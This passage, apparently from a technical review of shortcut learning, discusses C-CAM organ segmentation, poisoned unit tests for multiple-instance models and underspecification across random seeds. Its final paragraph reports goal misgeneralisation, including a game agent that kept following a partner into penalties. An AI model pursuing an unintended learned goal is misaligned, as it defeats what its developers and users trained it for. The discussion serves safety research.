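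Their method, C-CAM, uses the fact that organs have regular positions. It first computes a rough mask for every training image from a plain map. Let $m_{n,c}(i,j)$ be 1 if the mask for image $n$ assigns position $(i,j)$ to organ $c$, and 0 otherwise. The average over all $N$ images is

$$A_c(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} m_{n,c}(i,j)$$

C-CAM then sets the final map for organ $c$ to zero wherever $A_c(i,j) = 0$, so the map can't show the organ at a position that none of its rough masks included. A second component feeds a blend of these averages back into the classifier, much as CONTA did with its templates for photographs.

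Chen and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their areas. A Dice score of $D$ corresponds to an IoU of $D/(2-D)$, so a Dice score of 78% is an IoU of 64%.

| Organ | Plain map | C-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Liver | 58.6% | 72.7% |
| Right kidney | 42.4% | 84.8% |
| Left kidney | 47.3% | 81.0% |
| Spleen | 62.3% | 74.2% |
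| Average | 52.7% | 78.2% |

The kidneys improved most, as expected if position is what distinguishes them. In a breakdown by component, the position rule alone raised the average by 18.3 points, from 52.2% to 70.5%. It added only about 2 points on a set of prostate scans and a set of heart scans, each with a single target organ.

It is less clear how the method learned to tell the left kidney from the right. If every image showed both kidneys or neither, the labels couldn't distinguish them, just as they couldn't distinguish floors from ceilings in the room scans. Averaging the masks couldn't fix this, because the averages come from the same model. "Always" is therefore probably an exaggeration. A scan is a stack of slices, and a few slices that cut through only one kidney would supply the missing information, which the position rule could then extend to the other slices.

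The rule also assumes that every patient has the same anatomy and lies in the same position. Surgeons usually place a transplanted kidney in the pelvis, where the rule allows no kidney. The assumption fits photographs even less well, since a train can be almost anywhere in the frame. *WeakMedSAM* (2025) takes a different approach to medical images by building on the Segment Anything Model.

### Learning from what is missing

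Pathology slides are too large for a network to process at once, so researchers cut each one into many patches. They train on one label for the whole slide, which is the standard form of multiple-instance learning. A single patch of tumour makes the slide positive, so healthy tissue should never count as evidence against a tumour elsewhere on the slide.

Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, checked whether popular models follow this rule. They adapted the unit test from software engineering, a short program that checks one specific behaviour. Their version is an artificial dataset that a model can solve either by following the rule or by breaking it.

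In the main test, each item is a list of 16 numbers. Every group contains ordinary background items, and positive groups also contain one to four positive items. During training, each negative group has an extra "poison" item that is very easy to recognise. Either the presence of a positive item or the absence of the poison item is then enough to identify the positive groups perfectly. At test time, the poison item appears in the positive groups instead. A model that relies on positive items is unaffected, while one that relies on the absence of the poison item labels every group incorrectly.

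Raff and Holt trained each neural network on 100,000 groups. They also built two tests for a harder task, in which a group is positive only if it contains two different kinds of item. The first test uses the same poison, and the second puts 35 to 40 copies of a single kind into each negative test group to detect models that count items without telling the kinds apart. The table gives the AUC on test data.

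| Model | One positive item | Two kinds, with poison | Two kinds, with many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| GNN-MIL | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield | 0.488 | 0.503 | 0.515 |

The four models with 0.000 in the first column had an AUC of 1.000 in training, so they had learned the wrong rule completely. Raff and Holt also list the Hopfield model as a failure, but by their criterion a model fails only if it scores above 0.5 in training. The Hopfield model scored 0.495, so it had barely learned anything.

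The difference between mi-Net and the confusingly named MI-Net explains the result. mi-Net scores each item separately and gives the group its highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \max_j h(x_j)$$

When a group's score is the maximum of its items' scores, adding an item can't lower it, so a poison item can't make a positive group negative. MI-Net combines the features of all the items before applying a final layer, which can give the poison a negative weight. In the classifier behind a class activation map, an item can also lower the score, because the score is an average over positions and some positions can have negative values.

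In pathology, a model could therefore learn to call a slide cancerous because it lacks something. Suppose all the healthy slides in a training set came from a laboratory that marks its slides in blue ink. A model could treat missing ink as a sign of cancer, and then call a cancerous slide healthy because it has ink on it. Many later systems, including some for large medical images, build on attention pooling and TransMIL, and Raff and Holt suspect that these systems share the fault.

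The tests show that nothing in the design of these models prevents them from learning such a rule, but they don't establish that any hospital's model has learned one. In the tests, the poison appears in every negative training group and no positive one, and real slides rarely contain a signal that perfect.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it. An older method that ignores the multiple-instance rule by design also passed the main test, with an AUC of 0.998. More importantly for the railway problem, the misleading cue in this test is the absence of something, whereas rails and chest drains mislead by being present. mi-Net would pass the test but could still treat rails as the positive item. Taking the maximum may also make partial coverage worse, for the reason Zhou and colleagues gave for preferring averaging.

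A practical safeguard is to test on subgroups, such as slides from each scanner. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises this and notes that it works only if someone has recorded which slides belong to each subgroup.

### Equal accuracy, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the same source. If these models behave differently elsewhere, testing on data from that source can't show which one to choose.

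The study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines arbitrary details such as the starting weights. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the copies.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in varied settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
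| Heavily pixelated ImageNet | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images also poorly predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, which is closer to the problem of unusual context, accuracy varied only about twice as much as on ordinary images. All the copies did badly there, so choosing another seed would have helped very little.

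D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical models. Ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. The evidence was weaker for a skin classifier. Its accuracy varied more than chance would suggest for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

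They distinguish underspecification from what they call structural failure, in which the training data reward the shortcut. One of their examples is a skin cancer classifier that relied on ink marks doctors drew around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a classifier that ignored the ink would do worse on the ordinary test. Training data reward the hospital signal in the same way whenever pneumonia rates differ between hospitals.

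The two problems call for different remedies. If several models are equally accurate on the ordinary test, someone can pick the one that also passes a test with unusual contexts, without losing ordinary accuracy. If using the shortcut raises accuracy on the ordinary test, a model that avoids it will score lower there, so the data or the training objective has to change.

D'Amour and colleagues use variation between seeds to detect underspecification, and would expect a structural failure to affect every copy of the model alike. But a failure shared by every copy doesn't prove that the shortcut improves accuracy on the data, because gradient descent can lead them all to favour rails even when rails add no information. A more direct check is whether a model that ignores the rails can match the others on ordinary test data.

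Some AI safety researchers connect these failures to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) mainly studies systems that act, such as a game-playing agent that learned to follow an expert partner and kept following when the partner led it to penalties. An appendix recasts the pneumonia classifier of Zech and colleagues as a system whose learned goal was to detect the hospital. The comparison is useful because both systems fitted their training feedback with a rule that later failed. But the classifier did more than detect the hospital, since a pure hospital detector would have an AUC of 0.5 within Mount Sinai and this one had 0.805. The classifier also takes no actions, and the paper's definition requires only behaviour consistent with a goal,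 not an internal representation of one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues more broadly that finite training data always leave room for spurious rules, so some inputs will still cause misgeneralisation as models and datasets grow. The image experiments are consistent with this, but they don't show that a more capable system would pursue a harmful goal.
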